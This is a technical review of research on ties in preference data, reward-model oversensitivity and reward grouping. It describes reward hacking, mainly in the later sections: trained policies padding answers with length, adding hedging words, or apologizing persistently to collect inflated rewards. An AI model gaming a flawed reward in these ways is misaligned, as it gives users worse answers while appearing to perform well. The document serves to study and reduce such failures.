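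The language-model experiment used invented hotels whose true value depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Street number, building age, lobby size, number of employees and a few other details had no effect on value but correlated with it almost perfectly in the training data. The team trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with DPO on 5,000 strict pairs, either alone or with added ties, which made up 30% of the combined data. An informative tie paired two hotels of nearly equal value, one with the most attractive irrelevant details and the other with the least attractive. In uninformative ties, the irrelevant details still correlated with value.

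| Training data | Same correlations | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With uninformative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With ties, 10% of them informative | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With ties, 25% of them informative | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Informative ties did not lower accuracy on hotels like those in training, and they raised it by 22.5 points when the correlations reversed. In a separate series of runs, making 10% of the data ties produced half the gain that 50% did.

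The model with informative ties did better with reversed correlations than with none, which seems odd. One possible reason is that reversed details still follow value perfectly, but in the opposite direction. A small weight on them shrinks every Δ without changing which hotel scores higher, whereas the same weight on random details can change the order of hotels that are close in value.

The models with ties also trained on about 2,100 more pairs than the strict model, so some of the gain could come from the extra training. The uninformative ties partly control for this because they added the same number of pairs, and they account for 12.7 of the 22.5 points. The other 9.8 points must come from the larger contrast in irrelevant details. Adding the same number of strict pairs would be a better control, though the small network gained nothing from many more strict pairs.

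All these results come from artificial data in which the team knew the true value of every option. The team did not test whether tie training reduces flattery or wordiness in a large model trained on human preferences.

### Who decides that two responses are equal

Nobody can verify that two real responses are exactly equal in quality, but near-ties work almost as well if the difference in quality is small compared with the difference in spurious features. Suppose the mean squared quality difference in the ties is 0.1 instead of 0, and the quality difference is unrelated to length. In the example with 30% ties, the weight on quality is then 0.52 instead of 0.55, and the weight on length is 0.11 instead of 0.10.

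Ties help less when length misleads the judge. Suppose a judge counts four units of length as one unit of quality. Among the pairs this judge calls equal, the longer response is slightly worse, but the judge counts its extra length as making up the difference. Picking the winners of these ties at random doesn't remove the bias, because the bias affects which pairs count as ties. Training on the ties pushes a·q + b·l toward zero, which now happens when b is a quarter of a. In the example, the weight on length falls to 0.20 instead of 0.10, and with more ties it would approach a quarter of the weight on quality. These ties still help, because the model started with equal weights on the two features, but they can't make it less biased than the judge.

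If a few hundred or a few thousand ties are enough, that is a reason to spend more effort on them than on ordinary labels. Experts could check the ties with tools and plenty of time while less careful raters label the rest.

Developers can also construct ties. If they know that a model favors long answers, they can have a language model pad or trim a good answer and then check that the content is unchanged. If they only suspect certain features, they can vary several of them in the same way. Ties from ordinary raters, by contrast, reduce the weight on any spurious feature in which the responses happen to differ, including features that nobody has thought of. Developers who now discard such ties could use them with little extra effort.

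### Slight and aimed preferences

If a judge can recognize a near-tie, the judge could also look more closely and pick the slightly better response. Labels of this kind carry information about quality that random winners throw away. The following calculation continues the example and uses the same approximation. The extra pairs again make up 30% of the data, with a mean squared difference of 0.1 in quality and 5 in length:

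| Winner of the extra pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| No extra pairs | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Chosen at random | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Always the better response | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Chosen by the judge who counts length at a quarter of quality | 0.41 | 0.55 |

Perfect slight preferences beat random winners on both weights. But the judge with a mild preference for length makes the model worse than it was without the extra pairs. This judge still picks the better response in about 66% of these pairs, so its labels would look informative. The responses in each pair differ very little in quality but a lot in length, so even a mild preference for length decides most of the choices. Random winners are therefore safer unless the developer has good evidence that the judge ignores the spurious feature.

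Developers could also counter a known bias toward long responses by collecting pairs in which the better response is the shorter one. Each of these pairs pushes against length, while a randomly labeled tie does so only half the time. At Δ = 0.8, their average push is about 3.6 times as large as that of a randomly labeled tie. However, the push continues after the weight on length reaches zero, so too many of these pairs would teach the model to prefer short responses for their own sake. Developers must also identify and measure the misleading feature in advance to collect such pairs.

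### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie does nothing if the model already gives both responses the same score. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to get the same benefit from fewer ties. They first train a model on the strict pairs alone and compute its Δ for every tie in a pool. They then keep the ties with the largest |Δ| and train a new model from scratch on those ties and the strict pairs.

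Training on a tie in both orders gives an average gradient proportional to l × tanh(Δ/2), so a large Δ produces a strong update. Under the paper's assumptions about how the ties are distributed, a large Δ also makes the update more likely to reduce the model's reliance on the features it currently uses. Another method, which needs more compute, directly estimates how much each tie would reduce that reliance, but in most of the experiments it did about as well as ranking ties by Δ.

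The tests used a new version of the hotel task and a safety task. In the safety task, the safe response always wins, and in training it usually contains more of a certain emoji. The team made ties by changing only the irrelevant details of a winning hotel, or by deleting the emojis from a safe response. The table shows accuracy with the correlations reversed, with ties from a pool of 2,000:

| Model and task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties | All 2,000 ties |
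|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels | 27.2% | 62.6% | about 82% |
| Qwen3-4B, emojis | 63.4% | 71.1% | about 80% |

Each Qwen figure comes from a single run. Without ties, Llama scored 30.5% on hotels and Qwen 12.7%, so the larger model relied on the irrelevant details even more.

High accuracy with reversed correlations could also mean that the model had learned from the ties to use the irrelevant details in the opposite direction. The team therefore tested the models with details that were unrelated to value, where relying on them in either direction would lower accuracy. On hotels, Llama scored 92.9% with 500 selected ties and 85.7% with 500 random ones, so selection did reduce the reliance. On pairs like the training data, accuracy did not fall for hotels, but for emojis it fell from 96.1%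 to 92.6% with all the ties.

Adding ties to a model that had already trained on the strict pairs worked less well than starting over. With all 2,000 ties, Llama reached 80.2% on reversed hotels after continued training and 95.3% after a fresh start. Continued training also left large score differences between equally good hotels. The mean squared Δ on such pairs was 27.4 before the ties, 32.8 after continued training and 0.5 after a fresh start. A developer who discovers a spurious feature late may therefore have to repeat the preference training to get the full benefit of ties.

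Selecting ties by Δ could do harm when the ties come from human raters. If raters wrongly call two responses equal, a good model will score the better one clearly higher, and the pair will rank near the top. The selected ties would then contain an unusually large share of mislabeled pairs, and training on them would make the model worse at telling better responses from worse ones. The experiments couldn't reveal this problem because every tie in them was constructed to be equal, or very nearly so.

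### Reversing the label on style-only pairs

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, deal with ties that developers create by accident. They teach a language model new facts by training it on synthetic documents, then use DPO to help it recall those facts. In each DPO pair, a reference answer is the winner and the model's own answer is the loser, but about two thirds of the model's answers were already correct. In those pairs the two answers differ only in style, such as length and wording, so ordinary DPO makes a correct answer less likely because of how it is written.

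The method has a second language model score how well the two answers agree on the facts. If the first model's answer is wrong, the pair keeps its label. If it is correct, the method reverses the label so that this answer wins, and weights the pair by p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a wrong answer.

Suppose 30 of 90 pairs have a wrong answer, so p is a third and the weight is a half. At the start of training, each pair pushes the model toward or away from the style of the reference answers:

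| Label on the 60 style-only pairs | Push from the 30 pairs with a wrong answer | Push from the style-only pairs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer wins | +30 | +60 | +90 |
| Random winner | +30 | 0 on average | +30 |
| Model's answer wins, weight ½ | +30 | −30 | 0 |

Random winners counteract a preference for style only after the model has acquired one, whereas reversed labels cancel the mean style difference from the first step. This cancellation requires the style difference to be the same in both groups of pairs, and it is exact only at the start of training. Reversed labels alone have no natural stopping point, so the balance can drift as training continues.

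Standard DPO didn't improve the model's accuracy when it used the same reference answers as winners, but the new method did. On AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time, the model reached an accuracy of 0.982, answering with the old or the new fact depending on the period in the question. The full method also includes a penalty that keeps correct answers from becoming less likely, so the improvement may not come entirely from the reversed labels.

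### Why ties hurt in other DPO experiments

These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose translations and summaries got slightly worse when they added ties to ordinary DPO. The experiments differ in how the researchers made the ties and in what they tested:

| Experiment | Tied pairs | Winner in training | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Sampled responses with the closest scores | The one with the slightly higher score | Quality of new responses | Slightly worse |
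| Yamamoto and Kawahara, ordinary DPO | A reference answer and a correct answer from the model | Always the reference answer | Factual accuracy | No improvement |
| Moya and colleagues, hotels | Near-equal hotels with opposite irrelevant details | Random | Choices with reversed correlations | 64% to 87% |

The labels explain the second row well. The reference answers share a style, so always labeling them the winner teaches the model that style. Moya and colleagues warn that labeling ties in one direction introduces this kind of bias.

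That explanation fits Chen and colleagues' results less well, because the winners of their ties seem to have been close to arbitrary, at least in the summaries. On average, arbitrary winners act like random ones and pull the policy toward the starting model. When policies are tested on the quality of ordinary responses, this pull can hold back useful changes along with useless ones. Chen and colleagues didn't test their policies on data in which a spurious correlation had changed, where the pull might have helped.

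Noise may have added to the damage. A tie labeled with a single winner gives a flexible model a false preference to memorize. So do the random winners in tie training, unless developers enter each pair in both orders. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues got better results when they labeled the same ties as ties.

The two sets of findings are therefore compatible. One could test this directly by training a translation policy on data in which longer translations usually win, with each tie entered in both orders, and measuring quality on sentences like those in the training data and on sentences where the shorter translation is better.

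## Overfitting and reward hacking when equal responses get different rewards

Tie training is meant to stop a model from scoring equally good responses differently. Without ties, a single forced choice can start such a gap. Suppose a rater has to pick a winner between two equal responses, and the pair appears in the training data once. On this pair alone, the Bradley-Terry loss raises Δ at the rate σ(−Δ). Starting from zero, Δ then follows

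Δ + e^Δ = 1 + t

where t is the step size times the number of passes over the pair. The last column of the table is the average loss on labels from new raters, who split evenly:

| t | Δ | Predicted chance of the winner | Training loss | Loss on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 90% | 0.11 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 99% | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 3.45 |

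Every tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3 to Δ, so Δ keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Accuracy on the new labels stays at 50%, so a test that only checks the order of the scores would not detect the problem.

### Iterative data smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an early account of this problem. It offers an explanation for why a reward model's loss on new data often rises after one epoch (one pass over the training data), and why a policy that trains too long against a reward model gets worse by the true reward. In its simplest example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. The third response has a 27% chance of winning that comparison, and if it wins, training with the plain loss raises its reward without limit. With a weak enough KL penalty,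 the policy then ends up giving the third response, despite plenty of evidence that the first is good.

Stopping after one epoch helps because, if all rewards start equal, the first gradient step changes each one in proportion to the response's wins minus its losses. One lucky win adds 1 unit, while 731 wins in 1,000 comparisons add 462. This rule is crude because a response with 600 wins in 1,000 comparisons would score higher than one that won all 100 of its comparisons.

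Iterative data smoothing allows longer training by changing the labels along the way:

1. Train the reward model for one epoch on the current labels, which start at 1 for the recorded winner.
2. Move each label toward the model's own prediction: new label = (1 − b) × old label + b × σ(Δ).
3. Repeat with the new labels.

Zhu and colleagues set b to 0.7 in their language-model experiments. If the reward gap Δ in favor of the winner is 0.4 after the first epoch, the model predicts a 60% chance that it wins, and the label falls from 1 to 0.72. The best Δ for the pair is then 0.94 instead of infinity. On a pair that raters compared many times, Δ reaches the value implied by the win rate before the labels have moved much.

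The paper proves that the method settles only when all rewards are equal, which would make it essential to stop training before then. But the proof uses one shared label for wins and losses, while the algorithm as printed gives each comparison its own. A calculation for an isolated pair with separate labels shows that the two rewards can stay different, because training stops once the labels match the predictions. If one comparison changes the reward difference Δ a tenth as fast as it changes its own label, a pair compared once ends with the winner ahead by 0.05. A pair with 731 wins in 1,000 comparisons ends at a Δ of 0.95, close to the correct value of 1.

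Zhu and colleagues first simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses, using only one random seed. Training with the plain loss led to overfitting, as did training with a version that lowers the reward of rarely compared responses. With smoothing, the loss on new data kept falling until training converged.

They then took prompts and responses from HH-RLHF and labeled the pairs with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, so that they knew the true reward. Smaller reward models, with 125 million to 3 billion parameters, began to overfit after one or two epochs under the plain loss but not with smoothing. A policy trained against a plain reward model started to lose true reward within a few thousand steps, while true reward kept rising with smoothing. For both methods, they used the reward model checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, so the plain model's failure wasn't simply due to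 training for too many epochs. On a summarization dataset, the plain model's accuracy hardly fell, but the policy trained against it still did clearly worse.

The labels in these experiments contained random noise but none of the biases human raters have. Smoothing weakens labels that little other evidence supports, so it would keep a preference for long responses that appears in thousands of labels. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias may also contribute to both problems.

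Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models in *REWARDBENCH 2* and found that training for more than one epoch can help.

### The spread of hidden states

The final layer of a reward model multiplies the model's internal (hidden) state by a list of weights. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the size of these weights barely changes during training, so the model widens Δ mainly by moving the hidden states of winners and losers further apart. The sizes (norms) of these states spread out, and Hong and colleagues call this spread the main source of over-optimization.

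Their remedy adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

penalty = λ × (average reward of all responses in the batch)²

The reward models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and were trained on 51,200 pairs, with another reward model supplying the true preferences. The plain models were weakest on responses from language models that hadn't contributed to the training data. In one case, the rank correlation with the true preferences was 0.705 on new prompts and 0.587 when the responses also came from new models. The penalty gave the best results in all four kinds of test. A loss that pushes the scores even further apart did worse than plain Bradley-Terry.

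The penalty depends only on the batch's average score, although Hong and colleagues describe it as acting on individual outliers. If every winner scores 50 and every loser −50, the average is 0 and so is the penalty. The loss therefore still has no finite optimum when equal responses get a forced label. The penalty may help by discouraging the model from scoring all responses to some prompts high and all responses to others low, since that makes batch averages vary.

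In the reinforcement learning test, the true reward stopped improving halfway through training with the plain reward model and kept rising with the penalized one. The results for a larger reward model on RM-Bench were mixed:

| λ | Hard pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain Bradley-Terry) | 47.8% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

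The penalty improved accuracy on pairs with subtle differences and lowered it on easy ones. This could still be a good trade, because RM-Bench found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts a policy's performance. With λ at 0.001, the trained policy's responses were 39% shorter than with the plain reward model. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as judge, rose by only 0.6 percentage points, from 8.41% to 9.02%, which the paper reports as a 7% increase.

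### A perfect ranking with arbitrary gaps

Even a reward model that ranks every unequal pair correctly can score equal responses differently. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. They separate two abilities that ordinary accuracy combines:

discriminative ability = P(A's score exceeds B's by more than ε, if A is better)

specificity = P(the two scores differ by at most ε, if A and B are equally good)

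Here ε is the tolerance below which a reward gap counts as a tie, and oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. In most benchmarks, every test pair has a better response, so accuracy measures only discriminative ability.

Suppose response quality comes in whole levels, and a reward model's score is the level plus an independent error drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. Level 2 responses always score above 1.5 and level 1 responses below it, so the model always scores the better response higher. But two level 1 responses can score 0.6 and 1.4. On average, the scores of equal responses differ by a third of a point, compared with one point for responses one level apart.

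A tolerance doesn't fully solve this. Viswanathan and colleagues show that if the errors are spread evenly, a tolerance of ε gives a discriminative ability of 1 − ε²/2 for neighboring levels and a specificity of ε(2 − ε). The average of the two is highest at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 78% and specificity is 89%. Rounding each score to the nearest level makes both 100%.

Real reward models can be much further off. For the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", the reward model Skywork V1 gave Novak Djokovic a reward of −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3. Both answers are correct, since Djokovic won the men's singles and Farah the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah. With β = 1, the gap of 18 between the two correct answers would multiply the odds of Djokovic over Farah by about 66 million.

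### From random labels to longer answers

Small reward gaps can also change a policy if they depend on a property that every response has, such as length. Suppose raters make 100 forced choices between equally good responses, and one response in each pair is 200 words longer. If the raters choose at random, the longer response wins at least 55 times in about 18% of such datasets. With 55 wins, minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives the longer response a reward that is higher by log(55/45) = 0.20, or 0.001 per extra word.

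Now the policy writes ten equally good answers to a new prompt, with lengths from 100 to 280 words in steps of 20. Their scores differ by at most 0.18. The table shows how often the best policy would give four of these answers if each starts with a probability of 10% and β is 0.05. A "normalized" score is the score's difference from the group's average divided by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.057 here.

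| Length | Raw score | Normalized score | Best policy, raw scores | Best policy, normalized scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.10 | −1.57 | 0.9% | under 0.1% |
| 180 words | 0.18 | −0.17 | 4.5% | under 0.1% |
| 200 words | 0.20 | +0.17 | 6.8% | under 0.1% |
| 280 words | 0.28 | +1.57 | 33.6% | 99.9% |

With raw scores, the average answer grows from 190 to 243 words. Normalizing multiplies every gap between scores by about 17, so the policy gives the longest answer almost every time. The normalized scores would be the same if the reward model added only 0.00001 per word, because normalizing divides out the original size of the gaps.

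GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular reinforcement learning method, normalizes rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group with five correct answers scored 1 and five wrong ones scored 0, each correct answer gets a normalized score of 1. If ten equally good answers instead get evenly spaced rewards that increase with length, the longest gets 1.57. An arbitrary preference for length can therefore affect the policy more than a real difference between right and wrong answers.

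Other methods, such as the one in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024), normalize rewards over a whole batch of prompts. In a batch whose rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the longest answer's lead of 0.09 over its group's average would shrink to 0.045.

This does no harm at first, because all ten answers are equally good. But as training continues, the policy's answers get longer, and the longest answer in each new group again gets the highest reward. A 1,000-word answer scores 0.72 more for its length than a 280-word one, so it can outscore a concise answer whose better quality adds only 0.5 to its reward. The policy then gains reward by giving worse answers, which is reward hacking. If the reward gaps were unrelated to any property of the text, the updates from different prompts would mostly cancel out.

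Current reward models have biases of this kind. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence in five high-quality models, as well as biases toward the styles of particular language models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The policy exploited the inflated rewards by apologizing persistently, and training collapsed.

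Chance also affects which biases a reward model has. According to *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, reward models that perform alike on familiar data can score a policy's outputs very differently. The trained policies inherit these differences, which depend heavily on the random seed used in pretraining.

### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 directly tests how reward models score equally good answers. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts by hand with help from AI models. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers and many wrong ones.

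Accuracy makes up 60% of the score and margin makes up 40%. Accuracy requires every correct answer to score above every wrong one. Margin requires the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one to be larger than the spread among the correct answers. If a model scores the correct answers red 5, green 4 and blue 3.5, and the wrong answer brown 3, it passes on accuracy. It fails on margin because blue leads brown by only 0.5, while the correct answers are spread over 1.5 points.

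Among the leading models in the paper's main table, scores on Ties ranged from 60.6% to 88.3%. Larger reward models seemed to score higher. Those with 70 billion parameters scored between 83.1% and 88.3%, and those with 8 billion scored between 60.6% and 76.5%. Overall benchmark scores were poor predictors of Ties scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 75.4% across all six subsets but scored 67.2% on Ties, while GPT-4.1 averaged 72.3% and scored 85.4% on Ties.

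A reward model can have high discriminative ability and still give equal answers very different scores. If the worst correct answer scores 20 points above the best wrong one, the correct answers can differ by 19 points and the model still passes. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore also measured specificity on the same prompts, counting two scores as equal if they differed by at most 0.10 after normalization for each prompt. All four reward models they tested had discriminative ability of at least 93% but specificity between 35% and 45%.

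### Grouping scores into levels

To reduce oversensitivity without retraining the reward model, Viswanathan and colleagues sort its scores into groups:

1. Score each response four times, each time switching off a random 2% of the network's units. This technique, called Monte Carlo dropout, gives a rough measure of how uncertain each score is.
2. For every two responses, estimate the probability that their true scores differ by less than a chosen width.
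3. Group the responses so that this probability is above a chosen minimum for every pair in a group.
4. Give the lowest-scoring group the lowest whole-number reward, the next group the next number, and so on.

For Skywork V1, the width was 10 and the minimum probability was 0.8. If each score has a standard deviation of 2, two responses can share a reward when the gap between their scores is at most about 7.6. A gap of 3 gives a probability of 99%, and a gap of 9 gives 64%.

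Much of the benefit may come from the width rather than the dropout. Using more than four dropout samples didn't improve the results, and the comparison didn't include grouping by width alone. Dropout also wouldn't necessarily reveal a bias toward length, since the model may prefer longer answers whichever units are dropped.

The table shows the results on the Ties prompts before and after grouping:

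| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Official Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% to 97.4% | 42.4% to 52.5% | 80.2% to 69.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% to 96.0% | 45.2% to 50.4% | 71.4% to 56.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% to 82.6% | 41.4% to 78.5% | 67.7% to 45.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% to 85.4% | 35.4% to 56.0% | 49.4% to 43.7% |

Specificity and the average of the two new measures rose for every model. The official score fell for every model, mainly because a prompt fails on accuracy if even one wrong answer is grouped with a correct one. The benchmark alone isn't enough to determine whether this tradeoff is worthwhile, because that depends on what the policy learns from the rewards.

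### Policies trained on grouped rewards

The controlled experiment by Viswanathan and colleagues approximates the problem of forced choices between equal responses. In most of the training pairs, one response followed the instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both responses were equally correct, but the label favored the one with more hedging words, such as "possibly" and "maybe". The team trained ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models on this data, then trained policies against those models.

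With 20% hedging pairs, the policy first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it hedged more. At first, it answered a riddle by saying the answer was most likely a casino. By step 112, it wrote "You could be a Casino possibly" and kept adding "possibly" to later sentences. With grouped rewards, the policy hedged less and its task performance declined much less. Its answer to the riddle was the same at steps 64 and 112.

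With 10% hedging pairs, the raw rewards still did some harm, but less. Clipping the most extreme 20% of the rewards worked well here but failed badly with 20% hedging pairs, possibly because clipping removes large gaps, including real ones, and leaves small gaps between equal responses.

In a more natural test, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them from real chatbot conversations. They used the four reward models from the table, two KL penalties and three random seeds, and sampled eight answers per prompt. They then compared raw and grouped rewards by testing the policies on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems, for a total of 24 comparisons. Grouped rewards were better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons and never significantly worse.

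If grouping made no difference, chance would produce around three significant results in each direction. Ten significant gains and no significant losses are therefore good evidence that grouping helps, although the comparisons aren't independent because all three tests used the same policies. The lack of significant losses is weaker evidence that grouping does no harm, because with only three seeds, a single failed run makes the standard deviation so large that even a big drop doesn't count as significant. One run with grouped rewards did fail on mathematics, where it answered the examples in the prompt instead of the question. The same kind of failure also occurred with raw rewards.

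The tests measure whether the policy kept or improved its skills, so they detect reward hacking only when it damages those skills. A policy that became wordier but still answered correctly would score just as well. All the reinforcement learning experiments also used the same starting model and algorithm.

### What coarse rewards can hide

Rounding recovers every response's true level only if the errors are smaller than half the distance between levels. Suppose instead that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half that distance. For responses one level apart, raw scores put 92% of pairs in the right order and 8% in the wrong order. With two levels and a cutoff halfway between them, 71% of pairs are in the right order, 2.5% are in the wrong order, and the rest are tied. Coarse rewards therefore put fewer pairs in the wrong order, but they turn more than a quarter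 of the real differences into ties.

Viswanathan and colleagues prove that grouping at this cutoff improves the average of discriminative ability and specificity, even with normally distributed errors. But the average weights both equally, which won't suit every task. A developer who wants to turn good essays into excellent ones may accept some arbitrary differences in reward to preserve those that reflect small differences in quality. The theory also assumes that quality comes in distinct levels. If it varies continuously, grouping always hides some real differences.

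Ties also remove the gradient. When all eight sampled answers get the same reward, each reward equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from the prompt. This is the right outcome if the answers are equally good, but it wastes the prompt if they aren't. With two reward levels, if each answer has a 50% chance of getting the higher one, the chance that all eight get the same reward is under 1%. It rises to 43% if each has a 90% chance and 92% if each has a 99% chance. The policy therefore learns less from coarse rewards as it improves, unless the developer adds finer levels or harder prompts.

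Normalization makes the remaining mistakes more harmful. If one of eight equal answers is wrongly graded one level above the rest, its normalized score is 2.65, whereas the highest of eight evenly spaced raw scores would get only 1.53. Grouping helps if such mistakes are rare, or if they don't consistently favor the same feature.

### Tie-aware losses and long optimization

Training a reward model on ties could reduce arbitrary gaps in its rewards for equal responses while preserving small real differences. But most of the evidence for tie-aware losses, including experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues and by Liu, Pan and colleagues, concerns accuracy and calibration. Chen and colleagues compared policies at different KL levels, but they used DPO, which has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

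In longer reinforcement learning runs, Zhu and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Viswanathan and colleagues measured what happens as a policy keeps optimizing a flawed reward, but none of these runs used tie labels.

The argument that tie labels reduce reward hacking therefore combines results from different experiments. Moya and colleagues showed that training on ties from the start can nearly eliminate score gaps between equally good hotels. The hedging experiment showed that removing small gaps can keep a policy from exploiting a spurious preference. But grouping the scores also changed the gaps between good and bad responses, so the improvement may not come only from giving equal responses equal rewards.
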